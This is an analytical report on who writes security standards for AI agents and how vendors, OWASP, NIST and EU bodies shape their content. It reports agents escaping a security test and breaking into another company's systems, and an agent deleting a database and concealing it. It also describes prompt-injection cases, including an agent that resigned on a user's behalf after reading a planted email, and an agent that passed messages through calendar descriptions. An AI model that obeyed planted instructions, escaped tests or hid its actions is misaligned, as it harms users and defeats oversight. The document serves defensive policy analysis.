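# Who writes security standards for AI agents, and how authorship shapes what they require

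## What agent security standards are, who writes them and how to compare them

Agent security standards set out how organisations should build, run and supervise AI agents to keep them from doing harm, whether under attack or through their own errors. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps and carries them out using tools, files, accounts or other programs. In 2025 and 2026, vendors (companies that sell AI models, agents, cloud hosting for them or products that secure them), volunteer projects, standards bodies and governments in China, the United States and Europe all published such guidance. The documents differ in what they require and who must do the work. One possible reason is that some of their authors sell the products that the guidance would constrain.

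### Why agents need rules of their own

An AI agent can take actions itself, whereas a chatbot writes an answer and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidelines, used this distinction when it asked the public for advice in January 2026. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", software that gives the model tools. The questions cover only systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, such as sending an email, moving money or deleting a file, so they exclude a chatbot that looks things up in a document store.

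The best-known attack on such systems is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads so that the agent follows them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example that an automated attacker found while probing the agent in the company's own web browser. The attacker put an email in a user's inbox with hidden directions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its directions as authoritative and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply. OpenAI used the exploit to harden the agent, but expects that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never go away completely.

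Unlike in an older kind of break-in, the attacker in that story stole no password, and the agent had permission to send mail. The weakness is that an agent receives its instructions and the material it works on as the same kind of text. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, told NIST in its reply to the request that an agent cannot reliably tell legitimate tool output from instructions hidden inside it.

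The more access an agent has, the more damage an attacker can do through it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a purchasing scenario. An organisation gives an agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the actions came from a trusted agent. The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. This limits the damage but doesn't remove the problem, because an agent that answers someone's email has to be able to send email.

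Harm can also occur without an attacker. Anthropic described an agent with no access to email that discovers it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The agent stays within its permissions and pursues the user's goal, but in a way the user never meant to allow. US federal guidance defines a security incident around acts "without lawful authority", and Anthropic said this agent arguably had authority because the user had granted it access to the calendar. Rules built on a definition like this, such as a duty to report incidents, do not cover events that fall outside it.

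The other replies to NIST mostly agreed that agents bring something new. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that commenters thought basic security principles still hold but need adapting. Governments also had a practical reason to hurry, because OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework with system-level access, spread widely in early 2026 and drew several official warnings.

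### Kinds of document, and what binds anyone to them

People call many of these texts "standards", though few of them are standards in the strict sense and fewer still have legal force.

| Kind of document | Who usually issues it | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|
| Company framework | A vendor | The company's own rules for its staff; for customers, only a contract |
| Community list | A volunteer project | Reputation; buyers and auditors may ask about it |
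| Practice guide | A government agency or institute | Official advice; a regulator or customer may turn it into a condition |
| Voluntary standard | A standards body | A claim to comply, or a contract or law that refers to it |
| Harmonised standard | A European standards body, at the European Commission's request | Following it brings a legal presumption of compliance |
| Law | A legislature | Authorities and courts |

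A company's internal standards are mandatory only inside the company, but some become industry standards in practice. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) gives texts from Microsoft and Google as examples. A vendor with enough customers can therefore set a norm without going through a standards committee.

Harmonised standards are where private drafting comes closest to making law. Since 1985 EU product legislation has tended to state "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to European standards. The European Commission described the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. The Commission asks one or more of three recognised standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to draft a standard. It then reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From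 then on, anyone who follows the standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the burden of proof shifts to the public authorities, who have to show that the product does not comply. A voluntary code of practice, which the EU also uses for AI, carries no such presumption. At the time of the February reply, no standard requested for the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, had been referenced in the Official Journal.

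The verbs in a document also matter, because they show how binding each provision is. Under the drafting rules of ISO/IEC, the two main international standards organisations, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Technical specifications often capitalise such words. OASIS, a consortium that publishes these specifications, distinguishes a lower-case "must", which only describes an aim, from an upper-case "MUST", which anyone claiming conformity has to meet. Users can ignore a recommendation and still comply with the standard, but KANBrief (2015), a German newsletter on workplace safety and standards, warned that a judge or a business partner might expect them to have known and followed it.

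The strength of a document's wording therefore doesn't show whether it has legal force. A "shall" in a voluntary standard binds only those who claim to meet it, and a power company may give great weight to a "should" from a national security agency. Guides often ignore the drafting convention. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, for example, write "Prevent agents from autonomously executing high impact actions" under a heading that labels the whole list as recommendations. Counting verbs without considering the type of document would overstate how much such a guide requires.

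### Where authors can shape a text

Whoever chooses a standard's scope influences it before drafting begins. NIST's request covered hijacked agents, models with hidden backdoors and uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objective, but not the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. NIST covers misuse in another document, which may be why it left this out, but respondents who raised the subject could not expect much attention. In the EU, the Commission sets the scope of harmonised standards through its request, which for the AI Act lists ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.

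In the AI committee that CEN and CENELEC run jointly, experts who join through their national standards bodies write the text. The Commission stresses that it does not draft. Its officials attend the meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts. An expert who writes the first version of a clause has an advantage over those who later propose changes, if only because each change has to win support.

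Who takes part in writing standards depends partly on money, because companies can pay staff to attend years of meetings and small charities usually can't. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of how the EU rules apply to agents, attributes the low participation of civil society and academia in European AI standards partly to a lack of resources. Public funding helps somewhat. One EU-backed fellowship programme has paid more than €7 million to over 900 standards experts across all digital fields, or roughly €8,000 each. That would cover travel and some working time, but hardly long-term participation.

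Commenting is cheaper and open to almost anyone. NIST received more than 80 substantive comments in March 2026, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a digest from the Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank. NIST promised to post all relevant comments without redaction, a clearer record than most other stages leave, so outsiders can compare what each company requested with what the agency later publishes.

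Voting and approval come last, and the people who approve a text need not be those who wrote it. Commission officials have no vote in the European committee, but the Commission can refuse to cite the finished standard. It has ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, does not meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, because the two texts use different concepts of risk. A refusal can undo much of the influence from earlier stages if the reviewer has the expertise to notice what is missing.

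Documents also influence one another less visibly, through citation. European standards can refer to international standards or adopt them in full, and government guides list industry documents as further reading. When an agency borrows a list of threats from a text that vendors helped write, it also borrows that text's omissions, unless someone at the agency checks for them.

### Independent and mixed authorship

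A text is independently authored if no vendor wrote, sponsored or voted on it, even if vendors commented on it. Authorship is mixed if vendors share the drafting or the vote with public bodies, researchers or volunteers. For example, a guide that CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, wrote with seven companies has mixed authorship. A framework that a company publishes under its own name is neither independent nor mixed.

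These categories are approximate, and some texts fit them better than others. The joint guide from the six cyber agencies names no company among its authors, but its reading list includes a standard from ETSI and a ranking of agent risks from OWASP, a volunteer security project. The agencies also advise readers to work with major AI developers on threat information. Industry and its critics overlap too. Mallah (2026) wrote *NIST RFI Response* on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an independent organisation that studies large-scale risks from AI, and said that many of his points also had support in industry working groups to which the institute belongs. Some public bodies want companies to lead the writing of standards. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists "industry-led" development of agent standards as the first of its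 three aims.

Outsiders sometimes cannot tell who wrote a standard and have to judge its authorship from partial evidence. The only affiliation that the European AI committee's platform shows for an expert is the national body that appointed them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about this and about what it called the dominance of a few large companies. The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration by the Commission but suggested ways to make the drafting more open.

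### Two explanations of what vendors do to a text

One hypothesis holds that vendors narrow requirements to suit their costs and products. A vendor pays for each test, audit and redesign that a standard requires, and gains when the standard describes what its product already does. This can happen without bad faith, because engineers tend to regard their own design as the sensible one. The comments to NIST show preferences consistent with this hypothesis. Trade associations urged the agency to keep its guidance voluntary and non-prescriptive. Anthropic warned against "overly prescriptive approaches" that could fix designs too early, and argued that requiring a person to approve every action would remove much of an agent's benefit. Mallah, who had no product to sell, answered the same questions by calling self-assessment insufficient and wanted people without a commercial interest in the system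 to identify its risks.

The rival hypothesis is that requirements turn out vague or unworkable without vendors' knowledge. Companies run the agents, see the failures first and know which controls break the product. The Commission defended industry's role on these grounds in its reply to the Ombudsman, saying that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes highly technical people and that private companies are the main users of the result. Anthropic's comment is also fair evidence for this view. The company went through five NIST documents to show that none of them covers an agent that does harm while functioning normally, and it asked NIST to develop terms for such failures, which would widen the subject.

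Neither hypothesis holds up well in a simple form. Mallah's comment contains detailed controls, such as permissions that expire unless someone renews them and caps on how many further agents an agent may create, so people outside the companies can evidently write technically precise requirements. Vendors also have different interests. A security vendor may well push for more requirements that its own products help meet. Okta, for example, sells identity management and wants agents to have their own digital identities. Requiring this would cost agent makers money and bring Okta customers. ACT, an association of app developers, cautioned NIST against assuming that all developers have the capacity of the largest cloud firms, because small developers could not keep up.

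The hypotheses predict different things. If narrowing dominates, texts with vendor authors should cover fewer subjects, use weaker verbs and leave more to the customer than independent texts of the same kind. If knowledge dominates, independent texts should be harder to apply or test, and their extra obligations should look impractical. Both could be true of the same document. It is important to compare texts of the same kind because a volunteer project, for example, has no authority that people could be required to report to, so a missing reporting duty in its list may have nothing to do with who sat on the committee.

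### What to ask of each text

The comparison starts with who wrote, funded and approved each text, as far as the record shows, then turns to how strong its verbs are and who bears its duties. The provider is the organisation that supplies an agent, and the deployer is the organisation or person that puts it to use. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, calls agent security a "shared responsibility" of developers, deployers and users. That phrase leaves open who must do what. OpenAI's post on its browser divides the duties more concretely: the company trains and monitors the agent, and users should limit the accounts it can reach, check its requests for confirmation and avoid vague instructions.

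Five possible obligations then show how far a text goes beyond technical advice:

- External verification, a check of the agent or its provider by someone who is neither its maker nor its seller. A test by the provider's own staff does not count, however thorough.
- Incident reporting to an authority. Keeping logs, or telling the customer, is a weaker duty because no public body learns of the failure.
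- Limits on use. The six cyber agencies, for instance, tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.
- A way to stop the agent. Mallah asks that users be able to end any agent and revoke all its credentials through one simple interface, and that monitoring systems in riskier deployments have the power to shut an agent down without waiting for a person.
- Help for people harmed, such as a route to complain, a correction or compensation. A clause that assigns responsibility inside an organisation does not by itself give an injured outsider anything.

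A text that lacks one of these obligations is not necessarily worse, because each obligation has drawbacks. An automatic shutdown in the middle of a payment run, for example, could itself do damage. The absence is still informative when a comparable text includes the obligation.

### Narrowing

Narrowing means covering fewer subjects, weakening the verbs, or moving duties from provider to deployer. Suppose a first draft contains this invented clause: "The provider shall test the agent for prompt injection and for harmful actions without an attacker." A later draft could drop the harmful actions, change "shall" to "should", or replace "provider" with "deployer".

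- Fewer subjects: "The provider shall test the agent for prompt injection."
- Weaker verb: "The provider should test the agent for prompt injection and for harmful actions without an attacker."
- Duty moved: "The deployer shall test the agent for prompt injection and for harmful actions without an attacker."

The third version keeps every subject and the strong verb, so a reader who checked only those would miss the change. Moving a duty is sometimes right, because only the deployer knows which accounts an agent can reach in a particular office. But a deployer asked to test the underlying model may lack both the access and the skill to do it.

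Only a comparison with an earlier draft, or with a similar text by other authors, can show that a clause could have been wider, and even a clear case does not show why it was narrowed. Anthropic's comment cites a clear case in NIST's own work. The April 2024 draft of NIST's risk profile for generative AI listed misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems among its risks, and the final version of July 2024 dropped them. This is narrowing of the first kind, in a government document, and here a vendor was asking for the subject to be restored.

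## Agent security frameworks written by vendors alone

In 2026 vendors ran several groups of their own that write guidance for agents. If companies narrow requirements to suit their products, the effect should be easiest to see in these texts. Companies that sell chips, cloud services, software and security products did most of the drafting, though "vendors alone" is a slight simplification. Some members, such as Visa and Capital One, mostly use agents rather than sell them, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi, helped develop the TRACE standard.

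### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in late July 2026. Converge Digest counted more than 40 founding organisations. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, including Amazon, Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Okta, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. OpenAI and Anthropic are not members, as Cybersecurity Dive pointed out.

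The Open Secure AI Alliance promotes open-source security tools and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It argues that defenders can inspect and adapt open systems, and keep their defences when they change supplier. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* also argues that when many organisations can build on capable models, "rivalry extends beyond model developers to chips, applications, and services". NVIDIA sells chips, and most of the other members sell applications or services. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to closed models, which may be one reason they stayed out.

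The alliance's website divides an agent into seven layers: the model, planning and memory, the harness (the software that lets a model use tools), identity and policy, enforcement, recovery, and hardware. NVIDIA's August post describes a similar stack and names members' tools for each part. For example, Okta supplies identity and access, NVIDIA's own OpenShell restricts what an agent can reach, and Veeam helps restore data after a failure. Many of these tools are free, so the post does more than promote paid products, but free tools can still lead customers to paid ones. CrowdStrike, for instance, is adapting an NVIDIA model to write queries for its commercial log-search product.

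At first, NVIDIA largely directed the Open Secure AI Alliance. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, called that "a little troubling" and welcomed the Linux Foundation's takeover on 2 September. The foundation is a non-profit that hosts open-source projects and is funded largely by companies. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* reports that NVIDIA stepped back so that no single vendor would steer the work. The move makes the alliance more neutral between vendors but not independent of them. Researchers and governments may join, and the website invites members to "help shape guidance for policymakers and regulators".

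### SAFE and the duty to report incidents

The alliance's most demanding text is its proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, through which members would report what their agents did wrong. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat wrote the first draft with other members and opened it to public comment on 4 August. Weeks earlier, OpenAI agents had escaped a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

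Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the events that members would have to report. An agent might exploit another organisation's system without authorisation, breach confidential information, or keep probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Certain near misses count too. Members would also have to preserve the evidence, including prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials. The draft sets these deadlines:

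- Members notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours if there is a credible exposure of data.
- They send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- They publish a preliminary account of the facts within 30 days, where security, legal and investigative limits allow.
- They report on their repairs within 90 days.

These duties would burden members by requiring them to collect evidence of their own failures and publish part of what happened. Axios found no safe harbour in the proposal to protect them from the legal consequences. The draft also states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so a company would have to report an attack on a real system even if its agent had mistaken the system for a simulation. A vendor group that only wanted to keep its costs down would be unlikely to include this rule.

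Still, the proposal has large gaps. It would bind only those who join, so OpenAI would not have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. Most of the listed triggers also apply only to unauthorised actions, so they would probably not cover Anthropic's example of an agent that passes on a message through a calendar invitation, using access its user had granted.

SAFE also differs from its model, NASA's aviation reporting system. TinyFish, a company newsletter, compared the two. Pilots report to NASA, which is separate from the regulator, and the regulator waives fines for inadvertent violations that they report within ten days. SAFE reports would go to the alliance itself, and the draft lists removing identifying details only as a design principle. Governments could take part as "non-controlling observers", so members would not be reporting to an authority. The Linux Foundation says the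 scheme is for learning rather than blame or enforcement. Members who don't report incidents would therefore seem to risk little beyond their reputation. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but agreeing with a draft is much easier than reporting a first embarrassing incident.

The reports would also have commercial value. CrowdStrike and Cisco sell products that detect attacks, and learning about new failures early would help them improve those products. NVIDIA supplies a harness, which another of its executives compared to an aircraft's flight recorder. Outsiders would benefit too. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that existing ways of disclosing software flaws don't suit agents, because an agent that misuses access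 often leaves nothing to patch. He expected near misses to be the most valuable reports, which companies otherwise never publish.

### How TRACE records what an agent did

A SAFE report is only as reliable as the evidence behind it, and an administrator can edit an ordinary log. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a format for records that are much harder to falsify. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing (technology that protects data while a processor works on it), developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The group introduced it in June 2026, and OPAQUE contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August.

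TRACE relies on remote attestation, a way for one computer to prove to another what software it is running. It also uses hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file, but from which nobody can reconstruct the contents. With the project's reference software, the process works roughly like this:

1. A gateway program starts inside a protected part of a computer's memory. On AMD chips, as Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, explains, the hardware encrypts this memory so that even the cloud company's administrators cannot read it.
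2. The chip takes a hash of the software that it loaded and signs the result with a key built into the hardware. A verifier compares this measurement with the expected value and issues a verdict.
3. The agent sends its tool calls through the gateway, which checks each one against the organisation's policy.
4. The software combines the verdict, the policy's hash and a hash of the tool calls into a signed "Trust Record".
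5. A public log stores an entry for the record. The log only accepts additions, so nobody can later replace the record without leaving a trace.

The *TRACE v0.1* documentation on PyPI includes a sample record for an imaginary payments agent. The record lists the model (Claude Sonnet 4.6), chip type, policy version and data class ("confidential"). It also shows that the agent made three tool calls, but includes only a hash of them.

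Suppose a customer disputes one of those payments months later. The operator gives an auditor the policy and the list of tool calls, and the auditor hashes both. If the results match the record, the auditor knows that this policy was loaded at the time and that nobody has edited the list since. The chip's signature shows that the gateway was the expected software, running on genuine hardware. The auditor doesn't have to trust the operator's administrators for any of this, which is an improvement on an ordinary log.

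TRACE proves less about what agents did than Aaron Fulkerson, OPAQUE's chief executive, claims. Poireault quotes him as saying that its widespread use would let people limit what agents may do and "prove what they actually did". The record covers only what passed through the gateway, so if an agent has another route to the internet, TRACE does not record its actions there. The auditor also needs the operator's cooperation, because the record alone shows that there were three calls but not which ones. If an operator runs an agent without TRACE, there is no record to check.

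A valid record also does not show that the agent behaved well. The policy's hash does not reveal whether the policy is strict or permits everything. The agent that resigned on its user's behalf after reading a planted email could have produced a valid record, because it had permission to send mail. Someone chose the data class label, and the signature proves only that nobody changed it afterwards.

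One field in the sample is a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic doesn't give customers the weights of its closed models, so a customer's chip cannot measure them. The customer has to trust that field unless the company that hosts the model attests its own machines. Everyone who relies on a record also has to trust the chip maker, since a flaw that exposed the signing keys would let an attacker forge records.

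Requirements match the vendors' products most closely here. Version 0.1 works on certain Intel, AMD and NVIDIA hardware and on a platform named "opaque". Three of those four names belong to companies that developed the standard. An organisation with ordinary servers cannot produce a valid record. This restriction has a good technical reason, since a signature made by software alone gives little protection against an administrator who controls the machine. But cheaper partial remedies exist, such as sending a copy of every log to an outside auditor as it is written, and a group of chip makers has little reason to propose them.

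TRACE makes external verification of records easier but does not require it, though a regulator or customer could build such a requirement on it. Poireault reports almost 135,000 downloads of TRACE's software library in ten weeks, but automated systems download such libraries repeatedly, so the number of users is probably far lower.

### The Blueprint Alliance's four questions

The Blueprint Alliance, which twelve vendors announced in September 2026, focuses more directly on managing agents inside a company. The Taiwanese news report *AI Agent 安全新標準 跨產業聯盟力推企業通用模型* (林, 2026) says the members come from cloud computing, security, data and business applications. They are extending an earlier framework from Okta into an open reference architecture, a model design that customers can follow with products from different vendors. It is organised around four questions: where agents are, what they may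 access, what they are doing, and how to respond when something goes wrong.

林 names only Okta among the twelve. NVIDIA's August list, which includes Okta, shows what vendors in the same market offer for each question. The other companies in the table belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance and may not be Blueprint members.

| Question | What the architecture asks for | A tool or product that answers it |
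|---|---|---|
| Where are the agents? | Find and register them | Perplexity's Numbat detects agents on company computers |
| What may they access? | Limit each agent's permissions | Okta's identity management |
| What are they doing? | Monitor them as they run | Uber's detection system reconstructs an agent's actions |
| How should we respond? | Plan for incidents and pass warnings between products | Veeam's tools restore data to a known good state |

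Vendors offer something for every row, and Okta has the clearest interest. The architecture assigns each agent an identity and permissions that can be withdrawn, much as Okta's products do for employees. According to a headline from the same news service that week, Okta expects the market for agent identity to outgrow traditional identity management.

This is weaker evidence of narrowing than it may seem, because any competent framework would include an inventory, limited permissions and monitoring. Outside the industry, Mallah asked NIST for permissions that expire, and the six government cyber agencies recommend least privilege. It is more telling that none of the four questions is whether to use an agent for a task at all. The agencies did address this by telling organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work, which would leave companies that sell agent security with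 fewer agents to secure.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) shows a milder version of the same pattern. OASIS has hosted it since 2024, and its sponsors govern it. The founding sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. CoSAI describes one workstream that extends existing frameworks for secure software development to AI, another that is producing a list of security risks and controls, and a third that aims to "identify needed investments" for defenders. Such advice could help a security manager with a limited budget, but companies that sell the controls are poorly placed to say which ones a customer can do without. The workstreams produce reference materials rather than duties, so CoSAI requires less of its members than SAFE would.

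### The case for letting vendors write

Vendors can draft quickly. The SAFE draft appeared little more than a week after the alliance's launch, while the EU's formal process had produced no cited standards for the AI Act by February 2026. NIST, which wants agent standards to be industry-led, was still collecting comments in March. But quick drafting is only a partial advantage, since SAFE was still a request for comments when the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation.

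Interoperability is a better argument. Suppose a program on an employee's laptop detects that an agent has started copying customer files. The product that can cut off the agent's access may come from another company, and it can act in time only if the program sends a warning in a format that product can read. The Blueprint Alliance plans to use existing protocols, such as the Shared Signals Framework, to build and test such connections, and to publish the results. Governments can issue guides that tell organisations to revoke access promptly, but the vendors have to make their products work together. Kerravala (2026), in *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat*, argues more generally that technologies spread faster when they are open and interoperable, as networking and mobile phones did.

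Companies that run agents at scale also have experience that few public bodies can match. Uber's detection system, for example, handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, according to NVIDIA. That experience is a good reason to have these companies' engineers define message formats and test controls. There is much less reason to let them decide who must report an incident or which uses are too risky, because those decisions depend less on engineering and affect the companies' own costs.

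### A Chinese proposal with 55 metrics

One company-written text covers far more than the alliances' texts do. In July 2026, four employees of China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator that also sells cloud and AI services, submitted *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. The draft proposes 55 metrics: 10 for the model, 14 for its interactions, 9 for its behaviour over time and 22 for basics such as passwords, plug-ins and logs.

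The draft has almost no formal standing. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and no IETF working group has adopted this one. It expires on 6 January 2027 unless it is renewed. It is intended to be informational, so it would not become an internet standard even if the IETF published it. Its opening section says it should be cited only as "work in progress".

Each metric is the percentage of tests an agent passes. Weighted averages of these scores give a result for each of the four areas and then a total. An agent that scores 80 or more counts as low-risk, and one that scores below 60 counts as high-risk. Evaluators may adjust the weights to suit the type of agent and the business.

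Averaging can hide a serious weakness. With equal weights, an agent would score about 98 if it failed every test for instructions hidden in web pages and documents but passed everything else. The draft partly guards against this by also requiring that an agent graded low-risk have no medium-risk or high-risk defects. But its grading rules do not define those defects, and an agent with a score of 98 and one high-risk defect fits none of the three grades.

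Several metrics go well beyond what a seller of security tools would need. One tests whether an operator can shut down an agent remotely without leaving any process running. Another checks that the agent pauses and hands control to a person before a large transfer. Others cover bias, deletion of personal data, log retention for at least six months and the registration of algorithms, which reflects Chinese regulation. The attack tests use categories from OWASP, which also has vendor sponsors.

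The draft also contains a stronger sanction than the American alliances propose: a high-risk agent "MUST be immediately taken offline and isolated". It doesn't specify who must do this, so the duty could fall on either the provider or the deployer. It also doesn't require an evaluator from outside the company. The draft allows less disclosure than SAFE, whose members would publish a preliminary report within 30 days where they could. Evaluators who follow the Chinese draft must not disclose newly discovered flaws directly to the public.

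## OWASP's lists and its Agent Control Standard

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security and is best known for its top 10 lists of risks. Unlike vendor alliances, whose members are companies, OWASP relies on individual volunteers. But many of the volunteers who write its AI guidance are employed by security vendors, and vendors pay part of the costs, so that guidance has mixed authorship.

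### How the AI project makes decisions and who pays for it

OWASP's AI work started in May 2023 with one list of risks for applications built on language models. By April 2025, according to IT Brew's *OWASP expands its LLM guidance beyond ‘Top 10’* (2025), it had grown into the GenAI Security Project, with more than 600 contributing experts. In its September press release, OWASP (2026) announced that the project had passed 30,000 members on LinkedIn, though far fewer people write the documents.

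The project has its own board. Under OWASP's *Project Governance*, the current board and core team elect new board members. Anyone can make a proposal, and most pass by "lazy consensus", meaning they go ahead if nobody objects for at least 72 hours. When a decision needs a vote, only the votes of the board, the core team and the leaders of approved initiatives are binding. An outsider can therefore change a text by contributing work, but a fairly small group settles disputes. Lazy consensus also favours people who can follow the project's Slack channel during working hours, which is easier for those whose employers want them there.

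OWASP's *Antitrust Policy for Board of Directors* requires members of the foundation's main board to disclose conflicts of interest and stay out of discussions and votes on those matters. The AI project's governance rules have no conflict-of-interest clause of their own, and they don't limit how many voters can come from one company.

OWASP (2024) introduced sponsorship for the project in November 2024. OWASP's *Become A Sponsor* page explains that the foundation gives the project only limited resources and that sponsors help pay for operations, outreach, education and some research. Sponsorship has two levels, gold and silver, priced by company size. Sponsors get their logo in each publication, joint webinars and access to the project's media partners. Companies named on OWASP's *Sponsors and Supporters* page include Palo Alto Networks, Trend Micro, Snyk and HiddenLayer, which all sell security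 products, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

Sponsors matter to the project's leaders. In the email thread *Flagship status for two AI projects* (Brown and Clinton, 2025), co-founder Scott Clinton offered to send OWASP's board an updated "project business review", and the first achievement he mentioned was five new sponsors in a month. But the work doesn't strictly depend on sponsors' money, because under the governance rules every proposed initiative should have a version that costs nothing.

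### Who reviewed and endorsed the list for agents

In December 2025 OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with input from more than 100 people. Its co-leads were John Sotiropoulos, then head of AI security at the IT services company Kainos, and Keren Katz, a manager at the security vendor Tenable.

OWASP names all the contributors in the document itself. Three shorter lists give a rougher picture of who was involved. The slide deck *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) lists 11 members of an expert review board and 14 organisations that took part in the public consultation. The press release quotes 19 endorsers: one company and 18 individuals.

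In the table, each person or organisation counts once per list. People count under their employer, and companies under their main business. Security consultancies count as security vendors.

| Type | Review board | Endorsers | Organisations consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vendor | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| AI, cloud or other technology company | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Deployer | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Public body | 1 | 1 | 3 |
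| University or research institute | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Other non-profit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unclear | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 19 | 14 |

Seven of the 11 reviewers and 15 of the 19 endorsers work for vendors. The reviewers are better evidence of vendor influence, because they could ask for changes, while endorsers mainly gain publicity from being quoted in a press release. Of the seven vendor reviewers, two are from Microsoft and one each is from Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Cisco and the security vendor Zenity. The seventh, Chris Hughes, runs a security company, though the slides list him as a podcast host and author.

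Organisations that mostly use agents, such as Airbus, JPMorgan and the pest-control company Rentokil, appear only among those consulted. The same list includes Kainos and Tenable, the co-leads' employers. The press release also claims that the review board includes a representative of the European Commission. None of the board's eleven members works for the Commission, so this probably refers to Alejandro Saucedo of the Linux Foundation, whom the slides describe as an adviser to the EU.

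OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are missing from all three lists, though their staff may be among the 100 contributors. The listed vendors mainly sell security or cloud services. Security vendors can profit from extra requirements, so a list they shaped in their own interest may contain too many rather than too few.

### The ten risks and who has to deal with them

OWASP mostly writes its advice as commands, such as "Don't run agents without telemetry", and doesn't say who must follow them. The table combines the mitigations in Sotiropoulos's slides with security vendor Aikido's summary of the ninth entry. The last two columns are inferences from what each measure involves. "Builder" means whoever assembles the agent, which may be the provider or the deployer.

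| Risk | Example | Main mitigations | Who has to act | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal hijack | Hidden text in an email makes an agent send out the whole thread | Filter inputs, sign the agent's goals | Builder | Product |
| 2. Tool misuse | An agent told to "clean old items" deletes valid records | Narrow tool permissions, approval for each action | Builder, deployer | Design choice, organisational duty |
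| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | A powerful access token leaks to a less trusted agent | Credentials that work for one workflow only | Deployer | Product |
| 4. Supply chain | A third-party tool returns misleading instructions | Signed components, fixed versions, sandboxes | Tool supplier, builder | Design choice |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | An agent downloads and runs an attacker's script | Sandboxes | Builder | Design choice |
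| 6. Memory poisoning | False facts enter an agent's long-term memory | Check and isolate what it stores | Builder | Design choice |
| 7. Insecure messages between agents | A fake agent intercepts instructions | Signed messages, mutual authentication | Builders of all the agents | Design choice |
| 8. Cascading failures | One false alarm sets off automatic shutdowns | Rate limits, separation between agents | Deployer | Design choice |
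| 9. Misplaced human trust | A clerk pays a fraudster because the agent "verified" the payment | Forced confirmations, clear risk warnings | Builder, deployer | Design choice, organisational duty |
| 10. Rogue agents | An agent deletes a database and conceals it | Monitoring, kill switches, checks before it returns to work | Deployer | All three |

Vendors sell products for many of these measures, but most are design choices that a competent team can make with free tools. The advice not to give agents broad privileges or open-ended tools costs nothing to follow and may reduce the need for products. Hardly any of the measures fall on the company that trained the underlying model, even though goal hijacking is possible because the model can't separate instructions from data.

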